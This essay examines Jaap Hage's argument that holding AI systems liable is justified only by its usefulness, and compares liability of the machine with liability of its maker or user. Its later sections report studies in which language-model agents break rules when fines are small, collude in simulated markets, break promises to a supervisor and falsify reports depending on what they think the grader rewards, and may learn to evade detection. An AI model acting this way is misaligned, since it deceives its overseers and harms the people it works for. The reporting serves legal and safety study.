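# Jaap Hage on whether holding AI systems liable is useful for civil and criminal law

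## Why does Hage make usefulness the test of whether an AI system should be liable?

Being liable for harm means having to bear its legal consequences. In civil law that usually means paying damages, and in criminal law it means punishment. When a computer program causes the harm, the obvious candidates for liability are the people or companies that made or use it. Jaap Hage, a legal philosopher, argues that the law could also make the program itself liable. Hage studied law and philosophy at Leiden and moved in 1989 to Maastricht, where he worked first in the computer science department and then in the law school, according to Maastricht University's *Prof Dr Jaap Hage (J.C.)*. He held the chair of jurisprudence there, and Studia Humana's *Jaap Hage* now lists him as professor emeritus.

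Hage first took up the question in a December 2016 working paper, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (Hage, 2016). In the abstract, he describes his answer as "guardedly affirmative", saying that it depends on the circumstances but that it is sometimes desirable to hold autonomous agents liable, and not only their users. By autonomous agents he means computer programs that interact with the outside world without human interference, from stock-trading software to self-driving cars. In December 2017 the paper became a chapter of the same title in Keirse and Loos's *Waves in Contract and Liability Law in Three Decades of Ius Commune* (2017).

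In the journal article *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents*, published in August 2017, Hage concludes that there is no fundamental reason against holding AI systems liable, but adds that this does not show it to be desirable at present. Making programmers or users liable may work better. This conclusion is compatible with the abstract, which is about some circumstances rather than the present, but the abstract suggests a stronger case for AI liability than the article makes.

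The law might hold somebody liable because they deserve it or because doing so has good consequences. Hage thinks that nobody, human or machine, deserves liability, which leaves usefulness as the test. Most of the article is about why nobody deserves it. The part on consequences is short, and he calls his own answer to its empirical question speculative.

### Responsible and liable

The word "responsibility" is ambiguous, so Hage uses four senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role-responsibility comes with a position, such as a dean's responsibility for the well-being of the faculty. Causal responsibility is being the cause of something, as an earthquake can be. Liability-responsibility is having to bear the consequences. Capacity-responsibility is having the mental abilities required for liability, which a person with a severe mental disability who leaves a burning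 candle in a dangerous spot may lack.

Hage keeps two of these kinds of responsibility, cause and consequence. He argues that role and capacity are not separate kinds, because a role is a common ground for being responsible and a missing capacity is a ground for escaping liability. He calls an agent "responsible" when people ascribe an act to that agent as its cause, as when someone closes a door or kills a person, and "liable" when the agent must bear what follows. An agent can be one without being the other. Much less is needed to justify saying that a self-driving car caused a collision, and that braking late was something the car did, than to justify saying that the car should pay for the damage.

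### What the law can do

Hage rejects the common objection that machines should not be liable because, unlike humans, they do not act intentionally or from free will. He accepts this difference for the sake of argument but disputes its relevance. Scientists explain physical events by other physical events, and he sees no evidence that an intention, as something a person experiences, causes muscles to move. The brain state that accompanies the intention probably does. If so, a human act is part of a chain of physical events, just as a machine's "act" is, and the experienced intention has no effect on what happens.

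Hage argues that people speak of agents because they experience themselves as deciding and doing things, and project that experience onto others. He calls this the attributivist view, and rejects the realist view that intentions and free will exist independently of anyone's experience. When a person does something understandable and nothing outside seems to have forced it, others assume the person meant to do it. They also decide which pressures cancel the person's freedom. People attribute acts too, so a father who deliberately does not feed his baby counts as having acted, even though he made no bodily movement. Lawyers likewise pick out one event among many as the cause of the damage. Facts can be grounds for attributing responsibility, but nobody can observe responsibility itself.

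The same reasoning applies to machines. The law already treats organisations as agents and holds them liable for what it counts as their acts, so it can do the same with an autonomous agent. In *The compatibilist fallacy* (2017), Hage observes that a community with the right standard could hold all dog breeders together responsible for what any dog in the country did. Because the argument works equally well for dog breeders, it shows only that the law can hold machines liable and leaves open whether it should.

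Antonia Waltermann, a colleague of Hage's at Maastricht, makes this division between "can" and "should" explicit in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021). Waltermann disputes two claims: that the law cannot hold AI responsible because AI is not a "real" agent, and that it should not do so for the same reason. Legal history is enough to answer the first claim, since medieval courts tried animals, and Dutch law until 1957 required a married woman to get her husband's consent for legal acts. Waltermann answers the second with psychology. In one experiment, researchers made people move a finger by magnetic stimulation of the brain, and the subjects reported that they had chosen which finger to move. If people misjudge their own agency in this way, the feeling that humans are real agents is a poor foundation for a legal rule. Waltermann does not present such findings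 as proof that the ordinary view is mistaken, and they are not proof, because people could be wrong about one finger in a laboratory and still mostly know what they are doing. Still, anyone who says that AI is not a real agent also needs to explain why that should matter to the law.

Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, call Hage's case against the "cannot" claim "particularly clear and persuasive", but object that liability for machines would remain law only on paper.

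Hage's account of when people should attribute agency to a machine draws partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires whenever that best explains or predicts its behaviour. For example, a chess program "wants" to give mate, and a self-driving car takes a detour because it "knows" that roadworks block the road. By this standard some machines already qualify as agents, and as responsible for what they do. But the standard does not establish that they should be liable, because being able to predict a car's behaviour from its goals is not a reason to make the car pay damages.

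### Why nobody deserves liability, according to Hage

On the familiar retributive view, people should be held liable because they deserve it for what they did. Hage begins his argument against this view by distinguishing the justification of a judgment within a practice from the justification of the practice itself. In tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongfully caused damage, a court checks whether the conditions for liability hold, and if they do, tort law justifies the judgment. But understanding how the practice works from within does not show why we should have tort law at all.

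*The compatibilist fallacy* describes an imaginary community that predicts whether a marriage will be happy by having the groom draw up to five playing cards. Three red cards mean a happy marriage, and so does the ace of spades if it comes first. When a groom draws the ace of hearts and then the ace of spades, people argue about what the rules imply. Even the best interpretation of the rules would be worthless, because the cards don't predict happiness. Hage uses this example to criticize the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who, on Hage's reading, defended the ordinary standard of responsibility as the one that best fits what people already do.

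So desert needs support from outside the practice. The natural candidate is that the wrongdoer could have acted otherwise: he could have recognised that the act was wrong and refrained for that reason. Hage then asks what "could have" means. His proposal uses possible worlds, a device philosophers employ for talking about what might have been the case. A world counts as possible only relative to a set of constraints, such as the laws of physics or particular facts. Writing C for that set, his definition comes to this:

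*An agent had the capacity to do X, relative to C, if the agent does X in at least one world that satisfies everything in C.*

The more constraints C contains, the fewer worlds may be left. Suppose Jane did not visit her mother. If C contains only the laws of logic and physics, she could have gone, but then everybody has exactly the same capacities, which is no use to a court. If C also contains the fact that Jane cannot drive, and there is no other way to get there, she could not have gone. It is hard to decide where to stop adding facts.

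One option is to put every fact about the agent into C, along with all the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together fix everything that happens, so only one world remains and the agent could do nothing except what he did. If determinism is false, several courses of events stay open, but nothing about the agent settles which of them occurs, because everything about him is already in C. What he did was then arbitrary. Hage finds no ground for desert in either case.

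The other option is to leave some facts out, as lawyers do all the time. In Hage's example, a driver causes an accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. The lawyer counts the man's general ability to drive, ignores the distraction, and concludes that he could have avoided the accident and is liable. But nothing in the facts required the lawyer to ignore the children. *The compatibilist fallacy* adds a pair of cases in which a student called Katarzyna does not sign her exam. In one, a kidnapper who has her baby demands that she leave the exam unsigned. In the other, she is a drug addict who will get her drugs only if she leaves it unsigned. Anyone who says that the addict could have signed but the mother could not is probably relying on a view about what ought to move a person. In that case, Hage argues, "she could have signed" and "she is responsible" are a single normative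 judgment, so neither can justify the other.

If this argument works, neither machines nor people deserve liability, so desert gives no reason to treat them differently. That leaves the purposive view, on which liability makes sense if it improves the future by influencing the liable agent, influencing others, or satisfying people who want agents to bear the consequences of their acts. Hage says in a note that he accepts some form of utilitarianism, the view that right choices are those that maximise happiness. This matters to his argument because rejecting desert does not by itself make consequences the only thing that counts. Someone could reject desert and still hold that victims have a right to compensation from whoever profits from the machine.

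### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. In the version that matters for law, responsiveness to reasons is enough. Stephen Morse, whom Hage quotes at length in *The compatibilist fallacy*, requires only that a legally responsible person have the general capacity to grasp good reasons and be guided by them, even if the person doesn't use it on a given occasion. The distracted driver meets this standard, but infants and some people with severe dementia do not. Applying it doesn't require asking what the driver could have done given the complete history of the universe.

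Hage replies that compatibilism is true, but "trivially" so. If people make the standards for responsibility, they can make standards that fit with determinism. He thinks compatibilism lacks a reason for adopting these particular standards that does not come from the practice itself.

His argument is weakest here. Whether a driver can generally notice hazards and brake in time is a factual question, and one can test it without first deciding whether to blame him. The moral choice lies in the rule that this ability matters for blame and the noise in the back seat does not. That rule needs a defence, but not necessarily a circular one. One might argue that it is fair to hold people to rules they can normally follow, and unfair to hold them to rules they can never follow. Hage may well be right that Dworkin's defence begs the question, but he has not shown that every defence must do so.

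The philosopher Christian List suggests another source of support that does not depend on the practice of blaming people, namely success in explanation. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) attributes free will to anything that acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from and controls the resulting actions. He proposes to test whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to see it that way. For humans there are plenty, since economists and historians explain what people do by treating them as choosers and would need an entirely different method if they stopped. List also points out that judges can tell a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without supposing that the criminal could break the laws of nature. But List, who builds on Dennett as Hage does, applies the same test to machines and finds free will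 in AI much less far-fetched than one might expect. A compatibilist who takes this route may be able to defend desert for humans but unable to rule it out permanently for machines. Moving from "this system makes choices" to "this system deserves to suffer for them" is also a further step, and Hage's doubts about that step remain.

Hage returned to the subject with Waltermann in *Responsibility, Liability, and Retribution* (2021), a chapter mainly about criminal law. They treat compatibilism as a proposal to accept two views of the world, one from experience, in which agents choose freely and can deserve punishment, and one from science, in which there is no free will. They argue that the proposal succeeds only if someone shows that the two views are about the same thing and that it is desirable for both to coexist. This position is more open than calling compatibilism a fallacy. It also creates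 a problem for retributivists, because anyone who defends the belief in desert by its good effects is defending desert by its usefulness.

If Hage is wrong and some people do deserve to be held liable, usefulness would still matter, but it would no longer be the only test. A rule that made machines liable and helped nobody would still have little to recommend it. But a rule that did good on balance could also be wrong, because it let a careless maker avoid damages he deserved to pay by having his product held liable instead. Hage would also need a new argument for his claim that the difference between humans and machines does not justify treating them differently, since humans might deserve liability where machines do not. These problems would be easier to handle in civil law than in criminal law. As Hage remarks, courts in tort cases insist on blame less often than they used to. The idea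 that offenders deserve their punishment is much harder to remove from criminal law.

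## What is liability for, and could it change how an AI system behaves?

Hage assumes that liability has three purposes: to influence the liable agent, to influence other agents, and to satisfy people who want agents to bear the consequences of their acts. He does not argue that these purposes are desirable, and he thinks whether liability would achieve them is a question for empirical research.

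He sees all three as means to happiness. In an earlier Dutch article, *Recht en utilisme* ("Law and utilitarianism"), Hage (2015) tries to revive Jeremy Bentham's programme of using utilitarianism to guide legislators. On this view, legislators should judge rules only by their consequences, and ultimately only gains and losses of happiness count. It does not matter who gets the happiness, so more for some people can make up for less for others. Aims such as fighting poverty or protecting free speech are good as far as they contribute to the total, and when two conflict, legislators should choose the law that produces more happiness. Hage defends this only as a standard for legislators and does not ask individuals to live by it.

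Hage prefers happiness to the satisfaction of preferences because false beliefs can lead people to want things that won't make them happier. But if a false belief does make people happier, including in the long run, he thinks that is a good outcome. He can therefore include public satisfaction among the purposes of liability while rejecting the belief behind it, that agents deserve to be liable.

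Hage also discusses the objection that nobody can predict which laws will make people happiest. He argues that we should still judge laws by happiness rather than by something easier to measure, just as someone who has lost his car keys should look where he lost them, even if the light is better under the lamp post. Because prediction is difficult, he recommends small changes that are easy to correct. A legislator who took this advice might start by making one kind of AI system liable, such as trading software, and see what happened.

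Compensation is not among the three purposes, which is surprising because liability in civil law typically means paying damages. Hage could have added it as a fourth purpose without abandoning his utilitarianism, since compensated victims are usually happier than uncompensated ones. Without it, the case for making machines liable rests almost entirely on its effect on behaviour, because he expects liability to give the public little satisfaction. He argues that most people do not regard autonomous agents as real agents and so do not think that they deserve to be liable. He mentions a possible exception that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson pointed out to him. Some people believe that programs that earn money, for instance by trading shares, deserve to be taxed.

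### One trading program in three versions

According to Hage, whether liability would change an AI system's behaviour depends on the kind of system. To compare his cases, suppose a program trades shares for an investment firm. It sometimes places large orders and cancels them seconds later, which misleads other traders and costs them money. Suppose also that a court holds the program itself liable.

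In the simplest version, the program follows fixed trading rules that do not depend on liability, so the judgment will not change the orders it places. Hage concludes that there is little point in making such a program liable.

If the programmer foresaw that the program would be liable and added a check that blocks misleading orders, liability would have made the program more careful. Hage compares this intervention to eugenics. People may not want the human genome altered to make humans more obedient, but he thinks a similar change might be desirable in machines. If liability encouraged such changes, that would be a reason to hold AI systems liable.

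But it was the programmer who considered liability. The careful program has no information about it. Hage acknowledges that the effect depends on how someone else, most likely a human being, reacts. If neither the programmer nor the firm loses anything when the program is held liable, they have little reason to add the check. If they do lose something, the law might achieve the same result more directly by making them liable.

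The parallel with human deterrence is closer when the program itself has information about its possible liability and uses it to decide what to do. The information may be generally available or come from an earlier case in which a court held the program liable. Hage adds that the program must have a wider goal than its immediate task, such as maximising its profits or contributing to the well-being of society. A program that only executes orders has no goal that a fine could set back. A program that pursues profit can compare what a misleading order would earn with what it might cost, much as a human trader can, and its programmer doesn't need to have foreseen that particular order. Hage thinks it would make sense to hold such a system liable. He sees no fundamental difference if the program controls a car or a robot, since only the input and output devices differ.

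### How language models respond to fines

In 2017, Hage knew of no working system of the calculating kind, but he thought people could quite likely already build one. Companies now use large language models as agents that can read a rule and a penalty in ordinary language and act on them. Researchers have started to test how these agents use that information.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The models had to recommend one of five toner cartridge suppliers. An environmental regulation called for a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and ran each combination 25 times.

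When the prompt presented certification as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. In their own analysis, they took "unlikely" to mean about a 20% chance, so the expected fine was $480, while breaking the rule saved $2,400. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, an expected cost of $5,760. Compliance by Google's Gemma 4 fell to 48% under the $2,400 fine, while five models stayed at 100%. Each combination was run only 25 times, so some of the smaller drops in other models may be due to chance.

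The economic theory of deterrence predicts Gemini's response to the larger fine, but it does not predict that a small fine would be worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare the small fine's effect to a study of day-care centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw it as the price of being late. This is a problem for the purposive case for liability, since a sanction that is too small or too unlikely could make an AI system behave worse.

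The fine in this experiment also fell on the company. The models had nothing of their own to lose, but their instructions told them to be cost-conscious, and a fine is a cost. Other pressures could outweigh the fine. When the researchers stated the rule as a neutral fact, kept the fine small and had an employee plead an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time.

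Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, came closer to Hage's calculating program by letting language models run entire firms. Two firms sold the same two products and decided in each round how much of each to produce. Left to themselves, the models often divided the market, so that each firm concentrated on one product and faced less competition. The researchers give a condition under which fines should stop this, even if the firms care only about profit:

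*pS ≥ Δπ*

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Authorities can therefore deter collusion by detecting it more often or punishing it more heavily.

The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the ban made collusion worse on average. In the remaining runs, a monitoring program issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% up to 100% of a round's profits, and as a last resort suspended a firm from the market. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of these runs, and average collusion fell in all six combinations of models.

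A model that runs a firm and changes its production after being told that the firm faces fines does roughly what Hage described. His guess that people could build such systems looks right, at least for simulated markets. Still, the threat of sanctions was often not enough by itself. The monitoring program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or other sanction. The models also received a notice every round with their current status and guidance on how to recover from a penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from losing money and how much from repeated, specific reminders.

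In another experiment, sanctions that reduced the agents' own scores did not make them contribute more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In one version, players could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions. This option raises humans' contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it lowered the language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Some models punished the most generous contributors, so the decline may be partly due to how the models used punishment, and not only to how they responded to it.

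Language models can also simulate how punishment deters people. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as researchers made the punishments seem more severe. That result concerns how a model portrays people who face punishment, which may differ from how it would act if it faced punishment itself.

None of these researchers told a model that it would itself be legally liable, and no such experiment seems to have been published. The evidence concerns fines on a company, a simulated firm or a player in a game. These fines affected the models' behaviour to the extent that their instructions and training gave them a reason to avoid the losses. A fine on the model itself would presumably work in the same way, so somebody would first have to give the model money or something else to lose, and a goal that the loss would hinder.

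### The effect on other agents

Holding one agent liable is also supposed to influence other agents. Hage expects this effect to be weaker when the liable agent is a machine, because people do not identify with machines, but he thinks it may not disappear. People might think that if the law holds even machines liable, it will certainly hold humans liable. Other autonomous agents might "reason" that they will be liable too, provided they can respond to liability at all.

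The argument about people is not very convincing. Human traders already know that the law applies to them, and a trader who sees a court hold the software liable might conclude that courts will hold it liable instead of him.

Some experimental evidence supports the argument about machines. In some runs, Okamoto and colleagues told their purchasing assistants that a similar company had been fined. Where the assistants faced only a small fine, this raised compliance from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, hardly changed. News that another company had escaped an audit reduced compliance, though the effect was clear in only two models. These are large effects for one sentence of news, but the researchers put that sentence directly in the prompt. Outside an experiment, someone would have to make sure that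 news of a judgment against one system reached the others.

### Rewards in training

Developers already use something like reward and punishment when they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can change behaviour without the model having any idea of a reward, just as the programmer's check changes the careful program, so these changes don't show that AI systems respond to sanctions. Deterrence requires that the model's beliefs about the consequences affect what it does.

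Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

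A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a much larger gap in the late version. During training, the model's honesty seems to have come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence comes from a single training run, but it shows that a model can adjust its behaviour to its beliefs about how others will judge it, as Hage's calculating program must.

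It does not follow that the model would respond to a court, because the researchers did not test a legal penalty. Law appeared only in separate tests of coding style, where some documents described a fictional EU law requiring, for example, a particular kind of loop. Højmark and colleagues included this law as a control because they expected it to matter least to the models. Later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader against the law, the users and OpenAI's leadership, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. A fictional law about loops is a poor substitute for a real one with penalties, but the result gives no sign that this kind of training makes models more responsive to law as such.

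A court judgment also does not change a model's training unless a developer uses it for that purpose. If a developer does, then, as with the careful program, a human reacts to the liability and changes the system.

### Training systems to obey the law

If a human has to change the system anyway, its maker could instead train it to obey the law from the start. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates their proposal, such agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The idea draws on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, whatever their principals want. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan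 (2025) consider it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before governments entrust them with power.

This proposal aims for systems that follow the law without being deterred, whereas Hage's deterrence argument needs a system that would break the law if it gained by doing so. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explicitly allow for the second kind, since their fines are meant to work on firms that would collude without them. A law-following trading program would not place the misleading order even if nobody could detect it. If makers can build such a program reliably, the threat of liability adds little, and the experiment with small fines suggests that the threat could do harm by making a prohibited act seem permitted for a fee.

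Makers have not achieved this yet. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found that many language models follow illegal and harmful instructions to protect a company's interests. In the market experiment, a written ban on collusion had little effect, although a ban in a prompt is a weaker measure than training. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break EU law in response to harmless requests, and whether giving them the relevant legal text and telling them to comply helps. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step.

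Another problem, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out, is that many of the laws such systems would have to follow depend on human concepts such as intent, which are hard to apply to machines. Some acts that are harmless when humans do them may also cause damage when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. A trading program, for example, might obey every existing rule and still disrupt the market.

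Holding the system liable could help where training has failed, or where the law's requirements are unclear until a court decides. The maker could learn from the judgment what went wrong and retrain the system. But the maker would learn the same from a judgment against itself, and would have a stronger reason to act on it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using sanctions directly as feedback in training. This would be a practical way for a system to learn from having been liable, as Hage imagined. But the results from o3 suggest a risk that a model trained to avoid fines might learn to avoid detection, and continue to break the law where it expects nobody to notice.

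Holding an AI system liable would probably be most useful for influencing its behaviour when the system has its own money and goals and no maker or user can correct it. A fine could then affect what the system does, and the law would have few other ways to influence it.

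## Would civil liability of the AI system work better than liability of its maker or user?

Hage allows that liability for programmers or users may work better than liability for the AI system itself. He considers this an empirical question and expects the answer to vary from system to system and change over time.

Traffic law already varies in this way. According to the think tank interface, the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. Liability still falls on a person or company. Hage also considers holding the car itself liable, but he does not work out who would pay if a court did so.

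Compensation is not among Hage's three purposes, so he had no need to address it. By contrast, Ziemianin (2021) argues in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence* that a liability rule for AI must above all compensate the victim. Ziemianin also reports that Poland's 2018 AI strategy opposed legal personality for AI because nobody had explained whether people would pay for the AI's liability, whether the AI would have its own funds, or whether someone would have to keep a register of such systems. Hage leaves these questions open too.

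### A robot with a fund

In a hypothetical example that is not Hage's, a delivery robot has a 2% chance of causing €10,000 of damage to a passer-by. Its maker could prevent the accident by fitting a better sensor for €100. The expected damage is 2% of €10,000, or €200, so the sensor is worth its price.

A liable maker will fit the sensor, because it costs €100 and saves €200 in expected damages. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) describes this as the general effect of strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Whoever must pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the expected harm.

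Now suppose that only the robot is liable. It earns nothing, so the law requires the maker to supply a fund for damages, which the maker gets back if nothing happens. An accident can then cost the maker no more than the fund. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *F* the size of the fund and *c* the cost of the sensor. As long as the fund is no larger than the damage, the sensor pays for itself only if

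*pF > c*

With a 2% chance of an accident and a €100 sensor, the fund must exceed €5,000 for the maker to save money by installing the sensor. If the fund contains €1,000, the maker's expected loss is €20, so the maker does not install the sensor. After an accident, the victim receives €1,000 and bears the remaining €9,000. A maker with 1,000 such robots saves €100,000 on sensors. Passers-by can expect 20 accidents costing €200,000, of which the funds cover €20,000.

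A fund of €6,000 would be enough to get the sensor fitted, but it might be too small to compensate victims. If the only available sensor cost €250, even a fully liable maker would reasonably leave it out and pay for the accidents, because prevention would cost more than the expected harm. The victim would then get €10,000 from a liable maker but only €6,000 from the robot. A fund of €10,000 per robot would solve this, but the maker would have to set aside €10 million for 1,000 robots to cover expected damage of €200,000.

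Insurance is a cheaper way to guarantee payment. If the law requires €10,000 of cover for each robot, the victim gets the full amount. The premium determines whether the maker fits the €100 sensor. If the insurer can check for the sensor, it will charge about €200 more for a robot without one, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, so the maker will fit it. If the insurer charges the same premium for every robot, the maker gains nothing by fitting the sensor.

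Joint liability also changes the result, because the victim can claim the whole €10,000 from the maker. The maker then faces the same expected loss as if it alone were liable, so it fits the sensor, provided that it bears the loss in the end. If the robot's user had put €6,000 into the fund and the maker had to pay only the remaining €4,000, the maker's expected loss would fall to €80. The victim would still get full compensation, but the maker would not fit the sensor.

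| Who is liable | Maker's expected cost of leaving out the €100 sensor | Does the maker fit it? | What the victim can recover if an accident happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | €200 | Yes | €10,000 |
| Robot, with €1,000 from the maker | €20 | No | €1,000 |
| Robot, with €6,000 from the maker | €120 | Yes | €6,000 |
| Robot, with insurance at a flat premium | €0 | No | €10,000 |
| Robot, with insurance that costs more without the sensor | €200 | Yes | €10,000 |
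| Maker and robot jointly, with the maker bearing the loss | €200 | Yes | €10,000 |
| Maker and robot jointly, with €6,000 from the user | €80 | No | €10,000 |

The example assumes that the maker knows the risk and cares only about money. A maker that worries about its reputation might fit the sensor under any of these rules. But no version of the robot's liability works better than making the maker liable, and several work worse. The rest work equally well because the maker pays for the harm, directly or through the premium.

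### Could people hide behind the machine?

Brożek, Hage and Indurkhya (2017), in *Introduction to the special issue on machine law*, report that Joanna Bryson, Thomas Grant and Mihailis Diamantis apply the same test as Hage but think the drawbacks of treating machines as legal agents probably outweigh the benefits.

The robot with €1,000 illustrates their main worry, which is that people could avoid liability by letting a machine incur it instead. A maker might give each of its robots the smallest fund the law allows and have them do its riskiest work.

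Companies can shield people in the same way. Courts can respond by "piercing the veil", which means holding the people behind a company liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and they may find no rule that lets them do it for a new kind of legal person. Bryson, Grant and Diamantis give the example of the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states liable.

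People run a company and speak for it in court, and they may have to pay if it cannot. An AI system might not have anyone in these roles. Ziemianin mentions that in Poland, the members of a limited liability company's management board are liable for its obligations if its assets do not cover them. A robot has no board, so legislators would have to name somebody else, most obviously its maker or user.

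Hage could reply that he defends liability for machines, not full legal personhood. The law can grant legal personhood in parts, as it does for children and companies. It could give a robot a duty to pay damages and an account to pay them from, without giving it rights against people. This would answer the worry that machines might claim rights to people's detriment. But a maker could still shield itself from liability behind a robot that has a duty to pay and only a small account.

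A better reply from Waltermann is that the law can hold several parties liable at once. The Principles of European Tort Law, non-binding guidelines written by legal scholars, already contain a suitable rule. Under Article 9:101, liability is "solidary", or joint, when the same damage is attributable to two or more persons. The victim may claim full compensation from any of them, but no more than the full loss in total. If there is a reasonable basis for attributing only part of the damage to each person, each owes only that part. Whoever claims that the damage can be divided this way must prove it.

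The article discusses cases in which a person and their "auxiliary" are both liable for damage the auxiliary caused, as an employer and employee may be. A legislator could treat the delivery robot as its user's auxiliary, and the victim could then claim the €10,000 from either the robot or the user. Waltermann does not propose a specific scheme and leaves open whether holding AI systems liable is desirable.

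This reply shows that people can still be liable when machines are. But Article 9:101 applies only once several persons are liable, and it does not itself make the maker liable. If the maker was not at fault, and no rule makes it liable without fault, the victim can claim only from the robot. The law would therefore need a rule that makes the maker or user liable, and that rule would protect the victim whether or not the robot was also liable.

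### What would the system's liability add?

Even if the law has such a rule, the robot's liability could help a victim if the robot's maker goes bankrupt, because the robot's fund might survive the bankruptcy. But compulsory insurance for makers could also pay the victim in this case.

If the robot were liable, the victim might also not have to find out whether the manufacturer, the software supplier or the user was at fault. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) raise a similar concern that traditional rules might not identify who should pay when a robot makes its own decisions. Joint liability among the people and companies involved would solve much of this problem, since the victim could claim from whichever was easiest to find and leave them to argue about their shares.

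Human fault may also be absent. In Waltermann's example from German contract law, a software agent breaks a contract, but the company that operates the agent can show that it violated no obligation itself. The software lacks the legal capacity to be liable, so the other party bears the loss. Making the software liable would fill this gap only if the software had money, while making the operator liable for its software regardless of fault would fill it even if the software had none.

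People can also arrange in advance who will pay. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) discusses List's proposal that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if developers have designed it to be moral or an agreement transfers its liability to someone else. Da Silva considers the demand for moral AI too onerous. He also argues that transfer agreements can plausibly work only by applying independently justified norms about group responsibility, so AI requires no special norms. If he is right, there is even less reason to create a new kind of liability for the machine.

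### Maker or user?

Herbosch makes a detailed economic case for keeping liability with people and companies. Herbosch considers how the behaviour of the developer, the deployer who uses the AI agent, and the potential victim affects how much harm the agent does, and asks which rule would give each of them the right reasons to be careful. The analysis does not include the agent itself among these parties.

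The answer depends partly on whether the victim chose to rely on the system. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool can check its advice or go back to the lawyer. If clients could always pass on their losses, they would have less reason to be careful. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, or a patient whose doctor relies on an AI agent to read scans, may not know that AI is involved. Leaving the loss with them would not prevent any harm, so Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

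Herbosch favours strict liability for developers, with some exceptions. This would give developers a reason to improve their systems and to make the systems' decisions easier to explain, which helps users catch mistakes. Deployers would have a duty of care that becomes stricter the more they know about the system. If the developer has told a doctor about the limitations of a simple classification tool, the doctor should be liable for relying on it when it is wrong. The driver of an autonomous vehicle cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, so the driver should have a lighter duty. Developers would also have a reason to inform deployers well, because an informed deployer bears more of the liability.

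AI systems can benefit people who don't pay for them, for instance when safer cars reduce accidents for everyone on the road. A maker that bears all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may produce too few of these systems. Holding a robot with limited funds liable would encourage the maker to produce more by capping its losses at €1,000 per robot, but accident victims would bear the losses above that cap. Herbosch suggests that society should instead carry part of the cost through compulsory insurance schemes or public subsidies.

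This economic model does not measure what happened under different liability rules. It also covers only existing and foreseeable AI, which Herbosch describes as suited to specific tasks and lacking general intelligence. That description fits today's agents less well than it fitted those of early 2025. However, the argument for making developers liable depends mainly on whether they can still make their systems safer, and at present they usually can.

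### What legislators have chosen

When Hage wrote his article, the European Union was considering whether to make some robots liable themselves. In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament noted that robots could not be liable under existing law. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other solutions, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who would have to compensate for any damage they caused. By 2019, according to Ziemianin, the conclusion of EU initiatives on the subject was that legal personality for AI was unnecessary, because existing persons should bear the responsibility.

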